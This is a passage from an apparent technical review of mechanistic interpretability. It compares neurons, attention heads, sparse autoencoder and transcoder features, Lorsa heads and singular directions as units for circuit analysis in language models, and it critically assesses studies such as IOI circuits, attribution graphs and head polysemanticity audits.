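The nodes include blocks, heads and neurons, and the method trains all their masks together. Training rewards masks that keep the output probabilities close to the full model's, keep the right answer more probable than the wrong one, and let through as few clean activations as possible. After training, the method sets each mask to 0 or 1, and removing a block removes everything inside it. GPT-2 small needs about 55,000 masks, and training them took less than six minutes.

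Haider and colleagues tried this on IOI, on Greater-Than and on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Their layer-by-layer results for GPT-2 small give these totals for the hidden neurons in the blocks that survived:

| Task | MLP blocks kept | Neurons kept in those blocks | Share | Accuracy of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6 of 12 | 9,735 of 18,432 | 53% | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | 3 of 12 | 3,291 of 9,216 | 36% | 98.4% |
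| Greater-Than | 6 of 12 | 3,366 of 18,432 | 18% | 99.2% |

For Greater-Than, more than four-fifths of the neurons in a graph of whole blocks would be ones the circuit does not need. This is the best argument here for looking below the level of the block. But the circuits contain thousands of neurons, far more than the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for agreement, and the IOI circuit includes more than half the neurons in its surviving blocks.

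Haider and colleagues report that methods for pruning edges between components remove almost no neurons, but this comparison is less impressive than it appears because most of those methods cannot remove a neuron without disconnecting its whole block. The abstract's claim of pruning 59.8% more neurons matches the IOI figures for coordinates of the MLP output, which this report does not count as neurons. Their smaller circuits also reproduced the model's output probabilities less closely than the best edge-pruning circuits did on IOI (a divergence of 0.466 against 0.169) and pronouns (0.337 against 0.070), although the divergence was nearly equal on Greater-Than. Their method only selects nodes, so it does not show which of the surviving neurons affect each other.

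In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) studied IOI in Llama-3.2-1B with CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They decided in advance to keep 70% of units, so their neuron-level circuit kept 825,754 of 1,179,648 and their component-level circuit kept 371 of 528. The counts therefore don't show how few units the task needs, and the large neuron circuit isn't evidence against sparse ones.

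The more useful comparison is how well the two circuits work without the rest of the model. Both recovered the full behaviour when Seth and colleagues patched everything outside them with corrupted activations. When everything outside was set to zero, the neuron-level circuit recovered only 0.24 of the behaviour and the component-level circuit recovered 0.35. With a score that takes less compute and is based on a single gradient, the neuron-level circuit's recovery fell to −0.35, and its output favoured the wrong name on average.

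It is odd that 825,754 units do so badly on one task when 200 do so well on another. Part of the reason may be that most units in the larger set are not MLP neurons. The total counts 8,192 MLP neurons and 2,048 output coordinates for each of 32 heads in each of the model's 16 layers, so about 89% of the units are coordinates of head outputs, which have no privileged basis. Removing them one by one repeats for attention what Arora and colleagues consider a mistake for MLP outputs. Seth and colleagues also ablated parts of the heads, whereas Arora and colleagues left the heads alone. The result from Seth and colleagues comes from a single run, and it complicates the claim of sparsity mainly by showing that results depend heavily on what else the experimenter removes.

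### Models trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a model in a way that encourages order in its neurons, instead of looking for order in an existing model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

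A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The stream's coordinates also become meaningful, because rotating the stream would make zero weights nonzero and break the limit on connections.

Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Their nodes were single neurons, single coordinates inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, and their edges were the nonzero weights. To search for the smallest circuit that could still do each task, they trained an on-off mask for each node and replaced removed activations with their averages over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally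 well. Ablating the circuit alone severely damaged performance.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron activated on any opening quotation mark, while another had a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and the circuit's two attention coordinates had only 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which were in this circuit.

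Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on another circuit. The model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute that average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes in the complete model, and in ordinary models of similar ability.

A researcher who later replicated the work on simple English sentences also found clearly smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, but doubted that the circuits were faithful. The most worrying test used a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". The search should not have been able to find any mechanism for the nonsense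 task.

Other circuits did real tasks by a different method than the complete model used. For the pronoun task, one head attended to the name in the complete model but spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence in the pruned circuit. The circuit could still do the task because it kept only value coordinates that were active on names. Some nodes also represented different things before and after pruning.

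The replication also tested a simplified version of IOI, with prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun should match Leo. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. The complete model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, but many of the circuits from 77 successful pruning runs were wrong on nearly all of these prompts.

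This can happen because the search chooses removals by their effect on the final result. With enough nodes to choose from, it can find removals whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The masks that Haider and colleagues train carry the same risk. They report that their method kept very similar heads from five random starting points in a Llama model, but each run could have found the same shortcut. The risk is probably smaller with Arora and colleagues' method, which ranks the neurons by their scores and keeps the highest, without searching for a combination that works.

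The criticism applies to the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. The replication also mostly used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The replicator suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted errors in an unpruned model.

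Even if the circuits are faithful, they come from unusual models. Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have only preliminary results on using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Their work therefore shows that neurons can be good units in models trained to have sparse weights, but it doesn't establish that they are good units in Llama.

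### What a neuron graph leaves out

Dividing MLP blocks into neurons leaves attention heads whole. It would not change the nodes of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, since all of them are heads. Heads lack a privileged basis, so they have no ready-made equivalent of neurons.

Neurons can also be hard to describe. Only a narrow range of inputs will match a neuron's weights closely, but many unrelated inputs may match a little. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations could therefore be wrong for its weaker ones, which would matter if a circuit depended on them. Gated neurons are harder still to describe because they can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Arora and colleagues mark each neuron in their circuits with a plus or minus sign. Weight-sparse training does not remove the difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes in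 their string-closing circuit had exactly one meaning across the training data.

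## The case for learned dictionary features

Neurons work as units only if the model keeps its features in separate neurons. Dictionary features avoid this requirement because an auxiliary network learns which directions to use as nodes, in both attention layers and MLP blocks.

Learned dictionary features are supposed to separate the different jobs that one component does, and to capture in one feature what the model spreads across several units. If one head copies names and also joins up the pieces of long words, each job should get its own feature. If five neurons together represent "the subject is plural", a single feature should replace them.

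This might work because a dictionary can contain more directions than the space has dimensions. It can contain all three features from the earlier example, which lie at 120 degrees to one another. If only one of them is usually present, describing each activation with a single direction is sparse and accurate.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

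$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the SAE does not reconstruct. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small research model, have 64 times as many features as $x$ has dimensions.

An encoder computes the activations. In one common design it is

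$$f(x) = \operatorname{TopK}(W_e\, x + b_e)$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2$. Other designs let the number of active features vary and add a penalty on the size of the activations. In either case training rewards accuracy and sparsity, not meaning, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features mean anything and whether the model uses them.

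An SAE on an MLP block's output describes what the block wrote, but not how the block computed it. A transcoder addresses this by reading the block's input $x$ and predicting its output $m(x)$:

$$m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_e$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. Neurons in an ordinary MLP block have the same form, with $k_n$ and $v_n$ in these roles. A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP block with few active neurons, trained to imitate the original.

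Transcoders also make it easier to draw edges between features. Suppose feature $s$ writes to the stream and feature $t$ reads from it in a later layer. Leaving aside normalisation, $s$ adds $f_s(x)\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$ to the input of $t$, and the factor $e_t \cdot d_s$ is the same for every prompt. If the path between two features runs through an original MLP block, the block's nonlinearity makes the effect depend on everything else in the input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined SAEs with transcoders to make the graph through OV circuits and MLP blocks strictly linear, and computed each node's effect without a gradient approximation.

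### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues applied SAEs to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and treated the feature activations as part of the model's computation. The model's output stays the same because error terms add back what the SAEs fail to reconstruct, but researchers can patch units smaller than a whole component. Each node in the graph is a single feature or a whole error term at one token position.

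Marks and colleagues then used each node's gradient to estimate the effect of patching it, kept the nodes whose estimated effect was above a threshold, and did the same for the edges. The simplest gradient estimate was too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten blends of the clean and patched activations.

They tested the method on the same kind of subject-verb agreement that Arora and colleagues later studied. Around 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and around 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. With what they call neurons as nodes instead, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the behaviour.

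That comparison provides little evidence about MLP neurons, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's vectors, including those of the residual stream. The feature circuits also relied partly on error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and could contain many features. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, although removing those of the attention layers and MLP blocks did less damage. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the tests, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

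The better evidence for features is that people can read the resulting graphs. Crowdworkers rated the Pythia features significantly more interpretable than the coordinates. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues found features that detect whether the main subject is plural, others that detect where the relative clause ends, and others that promote a matching verb form. Gemma also had features that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track whether the noun is singular or plural. In a component graph, the same few nodes could contain all of these features. However, the graphs they labelled by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so roughly four-fifths of the behaviour depended on nodes outside those graphs.

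Features also allow more precise changes to a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. A person then picked out the features in its circuit that were irrelevant to the task, and ablating them helped the classifier generalise. Ablating whole heads would also have removed whatever else those heads did.

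### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the MLP blocks. Their replacement model uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP blocks. They studied an 18-layer language model and made a separate graph for each prompt.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scale factors in its layer normalisation.
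2. Run the replacement model with these quantities fixed at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and position, add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the output logits.
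5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

With the attention patterns fixed, everything between two features is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ therefore has the weight

$$w_{s \to t} = f_s\; e_t^\top J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

where $J_{s \to t}$ is the matrix that carries a vector from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads. If both are at the same position and the vector travels only along the residual stream, $J$ is the identity, apart from normalisation. If it travels through one head from position $j$ to position $i$, $J$ is $A_{ij} W_O W_V$. The heads have thus disappeared as nodes and become part of the edges.

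An attribution graph has the same limitation as RelP, because it treats where each head attends as fixed. On the IOI prompt, it could show a feature for "Mary" reaching the last position and raising the correct logit, but not what the S-inhibition heads contribute.

Error nodes limit the graph in a different way. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a behaviour backwards stops at an error node. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as only partially revealing the steps behind an output. Error nodes also guarantee that the graph matches the original output, however bad the transcoder is, so a match doesn't prove that the graph is correct. Researchers need to intervene on the features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets them set a feature to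 any value and observe the output.

### Dictionaries for attention layers

Attribution graphs still rely on the original heads to move information between positions. To divide the heads as well, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues stacked the averaged value vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained a single SAE on it (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). This design allows a feature to combine several heads, which a separate SAE for each head would not.

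The direction $d_i$ of each feature then consists of one piece per head, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}, \dots$, and the relative length of a piece gives a rough measure of how much its head contributes to the feature:

$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small. On average, 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in prediction error that zeroing the layer would cause. They inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret 80% of them. In the one layer of Gemma 2B that they tested, 90 features were active at a time, the reconstruction avoided 75% of the increase in error, and they could interpret 66% of the features they inspected.

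Kissane and colleagues studied a feature in a two-layer model that predicts "board" by induction. In a text that mentions a blackboard and later repeats "black", the feature activates on the second "black". They checked a million tokens and found 68 places where this pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. They examined all 68 and judged that "board" would have been a bad prediction there. They also estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, meaning that each performs several unrelated tasks, so features with such narrow functions would be useful.

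These SAEs reveal what an attention layer wrote, but explaining where the information came from still requires the original attention patterns. If a feature draws on three heads, it has three patterns, each of which also reflects the head's other jobs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to avoid this with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces the layer with thousands of small heads. Each reads one direction $w_v^h$ at earlier positions and writes one direction $w_o^h$:

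$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Lorsa is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original attention layer's output, so it is roughly the attention equivalent of a transcoder for an MLP block. For Llama 3.1 8B, He et al. replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active at each token.

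Lorsa recovered several known types of head, often in narrower versions. In Pythia-160M, one Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", and another mainly for last names. The "you" head corresponds almost equally to two of the model's original heads, so Lorsa represents in one head what a component graph would split between two. But both original heads perform induction, so each could also be doing the job on its own.

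In Llama, three Lorsa heads respond to the first number in the prompt "36+62=". One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way.

To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each Lorsa head or SAE feature in Pythia-160M and then use that explanation to predict its activity on other texts. In 24 comparisons between Lorsa and attention SAEs, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Lorsa heads are therefore about as interpretable as SAE features, and each head also has an attention pattern.

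However, each Lorsa head shares its attention pattern with many others. Lorsa's performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave the small heads small QK circuits, so they kept the circuits at full size and made groups of 64 or 128 heads share one. In Llama, the 32,000 heads in a layer have only 256 distinct attention patterns. He and colleagues also failed in early attempts to find Lorsa heads that determine where other Lorsa heads attend. An induction head depends on an earlier head in this way, so one of the simplest circuits built from whole heads has yet to be explained using Lorsa.

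### Copying does not fit in one direction

Anthropic researchers Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) argue in *HeadVis* that the problem is partly the shape of the units. Attention SAEs, Lorsa and multi-token transcoders all learn features that write in a single direction. The output side of each feature therefore has rank 1, while a normal head's OV circuit can have a rank as high as its head dimension.

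An induction head can copy whichever token it attends to, but copying different tokens requires different directions. A dictionary of rank-1 features therefore has to split copying into one feature for "board", another for "you", and so on. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features. Luger and colleagues suggest that copying and succession (such as going from "Monday" to "Tuesday") might each be better understood as a single behaviour.

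Dividing a head's copying among many features does little harm in a graph of one prompt, and may even help, because the active feature identifies what the head copied. But a graph meant to describe induction in general needs hundreds of nodes where one head might be enough. Copying is therefore a case where dictionary features split up a computation that a single component keeps together, which is the opposite of what their supporters claim for them.

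Training dictionaries on attention layers has also been difficult because many of the features never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, work first posted in August 2025, trace this to the activations themselves. They measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a large matrix of activations, and $p_k$ is $\sigma_k$ divided by the sum of all of them, then

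$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if the activations vary equally in every direction, and falls as they concentrate in fewer. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of its contribution to the model's predictions.

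This is consistent with the point about copying, because one head can write in many directions even if the heads together leave much of the stream unused. The unused part causes trouble for an SAE that starts training with random directions, since many of them point largely into it. In an SAE with a million features, 87% were dead, meaning they never activated on 10 million tokens. Starting the features inside the used subspace and using an optimiser suited to sparse activations reduced the share to less than 1%. Wang, Ge and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is still unresolved, but their remedy suggests that dead features are a solvable training problem. The division of copying is harder to fix because it follows from the design of the features.

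### Transcoder features that match neurons

The most direct challenge to dictionaries concerns MLP blocks, where they had seemed most successful. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the transcoders' features are close copies of individual neurons.

To make the comparison, they first gave each gated neuron an encoder direction. In the notation used for RelP, a neuron's activation is $\operatorname{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)(u_n \cdot x)$. When $g_n \cdot x$ is large, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is roughly $(g_n \cdot x)(u_n \cdot x)$ and its gradient is

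$$(u_n \cdot x)\, g_n + (g_n \cdot x)\, u_n$$

If the two factors are similar in size, this points along $u_n + g_n$ when the activation is positive and along $u_n - g_n$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. These thresholds have some basis, since in most of the transcoders the matching features formed a distinct cluster.

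Neuron features made up a minority of each dictionary but were active far more often than the other features. The table gives some results at a threshold of 0.6, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Features in transcoder | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
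| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

In attribution graphs, neuron features were rare in the first layers but made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. A feature's activity followed its neuron's, but the feature typically activated only about a third as often, mostly when the neuron was strongly active.

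Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested whether separate training runs would learn the same features. They trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder. With 32,000 features, 9,800 were stable, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. About 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the others. Widening the transcoder to a million features raised the number of stable ones only to 22,000, which is close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer.

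However, the paper's claim that only neuron features are stable is too strong. In the transcoder with a million features, slightly more than half of the stable features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that transcoders trained with a different activation function, JumpReLU, have many stable features that are not neuron features. They did not investigate these features.

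Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP block's. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each input coordinate affects each output coordinate, so it reflects how the block computes as well as what it outputs. In Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This suggests that the other features help predict the block's output without following its computation. However, the test covers only small changes, and they did not check whether the result holds for larger interventions.

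If neurons contain most of what matters, it should be possible to use them without a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and compared the result with transcoders in two ways. Reconstruction error measures how far the replacement's output vectors are from the originals. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of ACDC, measures the change in the model's final probabilities. Pruned neurons did badly on both in Gemma 3 4B until the researchers trained a linear map to correct their combined output:

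$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\, y + b$$

where $y$ is the output of the pruned block. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model tested, but still a higher reconstruction error. Adding a direct linear path from the block's input improved reconstruction without improving KL divergence. The researchers infer that transcoders spend some of their features on parts of the output that do not affect the model's behaviour.

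The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly on KL divergence and do not mention giving the transcoders the same training. The correction also changes the direction each neuron writes, so the replacement is no longer made purely of the model's own units. With 10 to 100 units active per token, the Gemma transcoders did better than neurons on a different score, which measures how much of an attribution graph's influence avoids error nodes.

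Dictionary features had a clear advantage over neurons on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases such as "social security", selected the single unit that best detected each, and looked at the text that activated that unit most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the selected transcoder features and none of the selected neurons. The size of the advantage depended on the transcoder's training method. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder reached 21.7% and another, trained by a simpler method, reached 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

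Features could also be clearer than neurons when a concept was spread over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 but no neuron specific to red. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Neurons were also harder to tell apart than transcoder features when examples came from their full range of activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then did noticeably worse for neurons at deciding which of two units a piece of text had activated. When the examples came from only the strongest activations, it did about equally well for neurons and features.

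These results weaken the case for transcoders in the later layers of dense models, where researchers could often use the neurons themselves. That would avoid training a transcoder and much of the uncertainty about whether a feature is real. The results don't support going back to whole MLP blocks, since neurons and features are both far smaller units. They also have little bearing on dictionaries for attention layers or the residual stream, which have no MLP neurons for features to copy.

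A feature also doesn't have to match a neuron to be real. If a model stores a concept in superposition across ten neurons, the correct feature will not match any one of them. The failure to recur is more damaging, because a feature that the model really uses should turn up whatever the starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder whose encoders started near the directions of neurons. The share of features with at least moderately neuron-like encoders rose from 11% to 92%, yet the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore describe a block equally well while dividing it into very different units, so good reconstruction alone cannot establish which contains the model's causal units.

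## How many unrelated jobs one head does, and the case for splitting heads into directions

A circuit built from one task's prompts describes what a head does on those prompts, but the same head may do something unrelated on other text. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to study heads on ordinary text, as one group did for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

### An audit of every head in GPT-2 small

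Kissane and colleagues used their attention SAEs to judge whether the features tied to each head had a common theme. For each head, they ranked the features in its layer by the head's share of each feature's direction and took the top ten. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature, the earlier tokens it drew on and the next tokens it promoted. They found a common theme for head 8.1, where each feature picks up an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and raises the probability of the same preposition. All ten features of head 6.9 were induction features.

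Only 14 heads (9.7%) had ten closely related features. Kissane and colleagues infer that the other 130, about 90%, perform at least two different tasks. Eight of those 130 (5.6% of all heads) had only one or two features unrelated to the rest. If those eight count as having a single role, the share of polysemantic heads falls to about 85%.

These figures depend on one person's judgement of what counts as the same role. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and promote words related to it. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the head could equally be a general-purpose topic head. The method can also miss roles, since it considers only ten features per head and favours features that a single head writes. A head judged polysemantic therefore probably does several things, but a head judged to have one role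 may have others outside its top ten features.

Kissane and colleagues checked one head without SAEs. The top features of head 10.2 suggested it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random strings at the end of web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 has two jobs, but they did not report a similar check for the other 129 heads.

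Some heads in the IOI circuit had no top features that matched their roles in the circuit, perhaps because IOI is not what those heads mainly do. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the earlier "John", but not how the model represents that position. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the model represents it by whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

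To test this, Kissane and colleagues patched in attention outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, measured against zeroing those outputs. Patching in outputs from sentences that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%. A graph of whole heads would look the same whichever kind of position the heads passed on.

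The SAEs also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 needs only the current token to match, while head 5.1 mostly needs at least two tokens in a row to match. When Kissane and colleagues took real examples of longer matches and replaced an earlier token so that only one token still matched, the average attention of 5.1 to the token it would normally copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of 5.5 was still 0.43. The label "induction head" can therefore be too broad, since it covers both behaviors, as well as too narrow.

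### A head with three jobs and a head with one broad job

Luger and colleagues examined individual heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a wide range of text. Earlier research had identified one of these heads in a task about line widths, where it attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the line's length. On other text, the same head also links the tokens that make up a year or a long word. The model receives "1776" as the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

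Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours might still have been instances of one job. To check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it separately to the head's queries, keys and outputs, for the pairs of tokens where the head wrote the most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters each time and accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

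Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, but they treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect attention. A more direct test would be to split the head into several, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original. They also chose this head because its behaviours separated so cleanly, which makes it atypical.

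The second head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, and PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. The head also helped with sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. In each case, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant.

The features were different in each case, so the head could still have been doing many jobs that looked alike. To check, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream but close to it inside the head. When they did the same with a feature for years in the line-width head, all its nearest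 neighbours were also about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job, but they examined only a few examples and had no description of that job precise enough to test.

Both heads do what the original tasks suggested, but a name taken from one task doesn't necessarily describe what a head does on other text. The first head has two jobs besides line width, and answer selection is only a small part of the second head's one job. The second case also suggests that the 90% figure for GPT-2 small could be too high, because ten features about multiple choice, sentiment and dialogue would look unrelated even if the head treated them all the same way.

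A third head in Luger and colleagues' study shows that a narrow experiment can give nearly perfect results and still lead to a poor description of a head. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all five were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. But on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. The researchers think they isolated only part of what the head does with places.

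Tests for induction have a similar limitation because they check for repeated tokens. One head in Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the newline after "dream" and promotes a newline. It matches the vowel sound instead of the token, so a score based on exact repetition would underrate it.

### Several jobs without superposition

A head can do unrelated jobs without superposition because it has many dimensions to write in. Suppose that the residual stream has four coordinates. The first is active on digits and the second on fragments of web addresses, and a head has the OV circuit

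$$W_O W_V = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The head writes $(0,0,1,0)$ when it attends to a digit, $(1,0,0,0)$, and $(0,0,0,1)$ when it attends to a fragment of an address, $(0,1,0,0)$. The two outputs are perpendicular, so a later component can read either one without the other. The head is polysemantic, but each of its two features has its own dimension, so they are not in superposition. A head in GPT-2 small could write up to 64 perpendicular outputs this way.

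A neuron writes in only one dimension, because its output is always a multiple of the same vector $v_n$. If a digit and an address fragment activate it equally, its output is identical for both. Other neurons may resolve the ambiguity, as in the earlier example where the two features lay along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The jobs of a head are still not fully independent, because they share one attention pattern. Suppose the current token triggers attention to both a digit and an address fragment, which are at different earlier positions and have equally high scores. Each then gets about half the attention, so the head writes each output at about half strength. The jobs can also mix if one position contains both features, because the head copies both even if only the digit caused it to attend there. The line-width head mostly avoids the first problem because its three behaviours start from different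 kinds of token, such as a newline or the last three digits of a year.

The number of jobs a head does may depend partly on how many heads the model has. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reports that small transformers could learn to add five-digit numbers with two, three or four heads. With two heads, one attended to several pairs of tokens, which suggested that it did several jobs. With three, each head had its own attention pattern. With four, two heads had the same pattern and seemed to share a job.

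### Singular vectors as candidate units

If a head's jobs use perpendicular directions, a graph could separate them by treating each direction as a node. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a set of candidate directions directly from the head's weights, without training a dictionary. It rewrites the OV circuit as

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term reads how much of the input lies along $v_k$, multiplies that amount by a strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The $v_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms, or 65 if biases are included. The sum has no reconstruction error.

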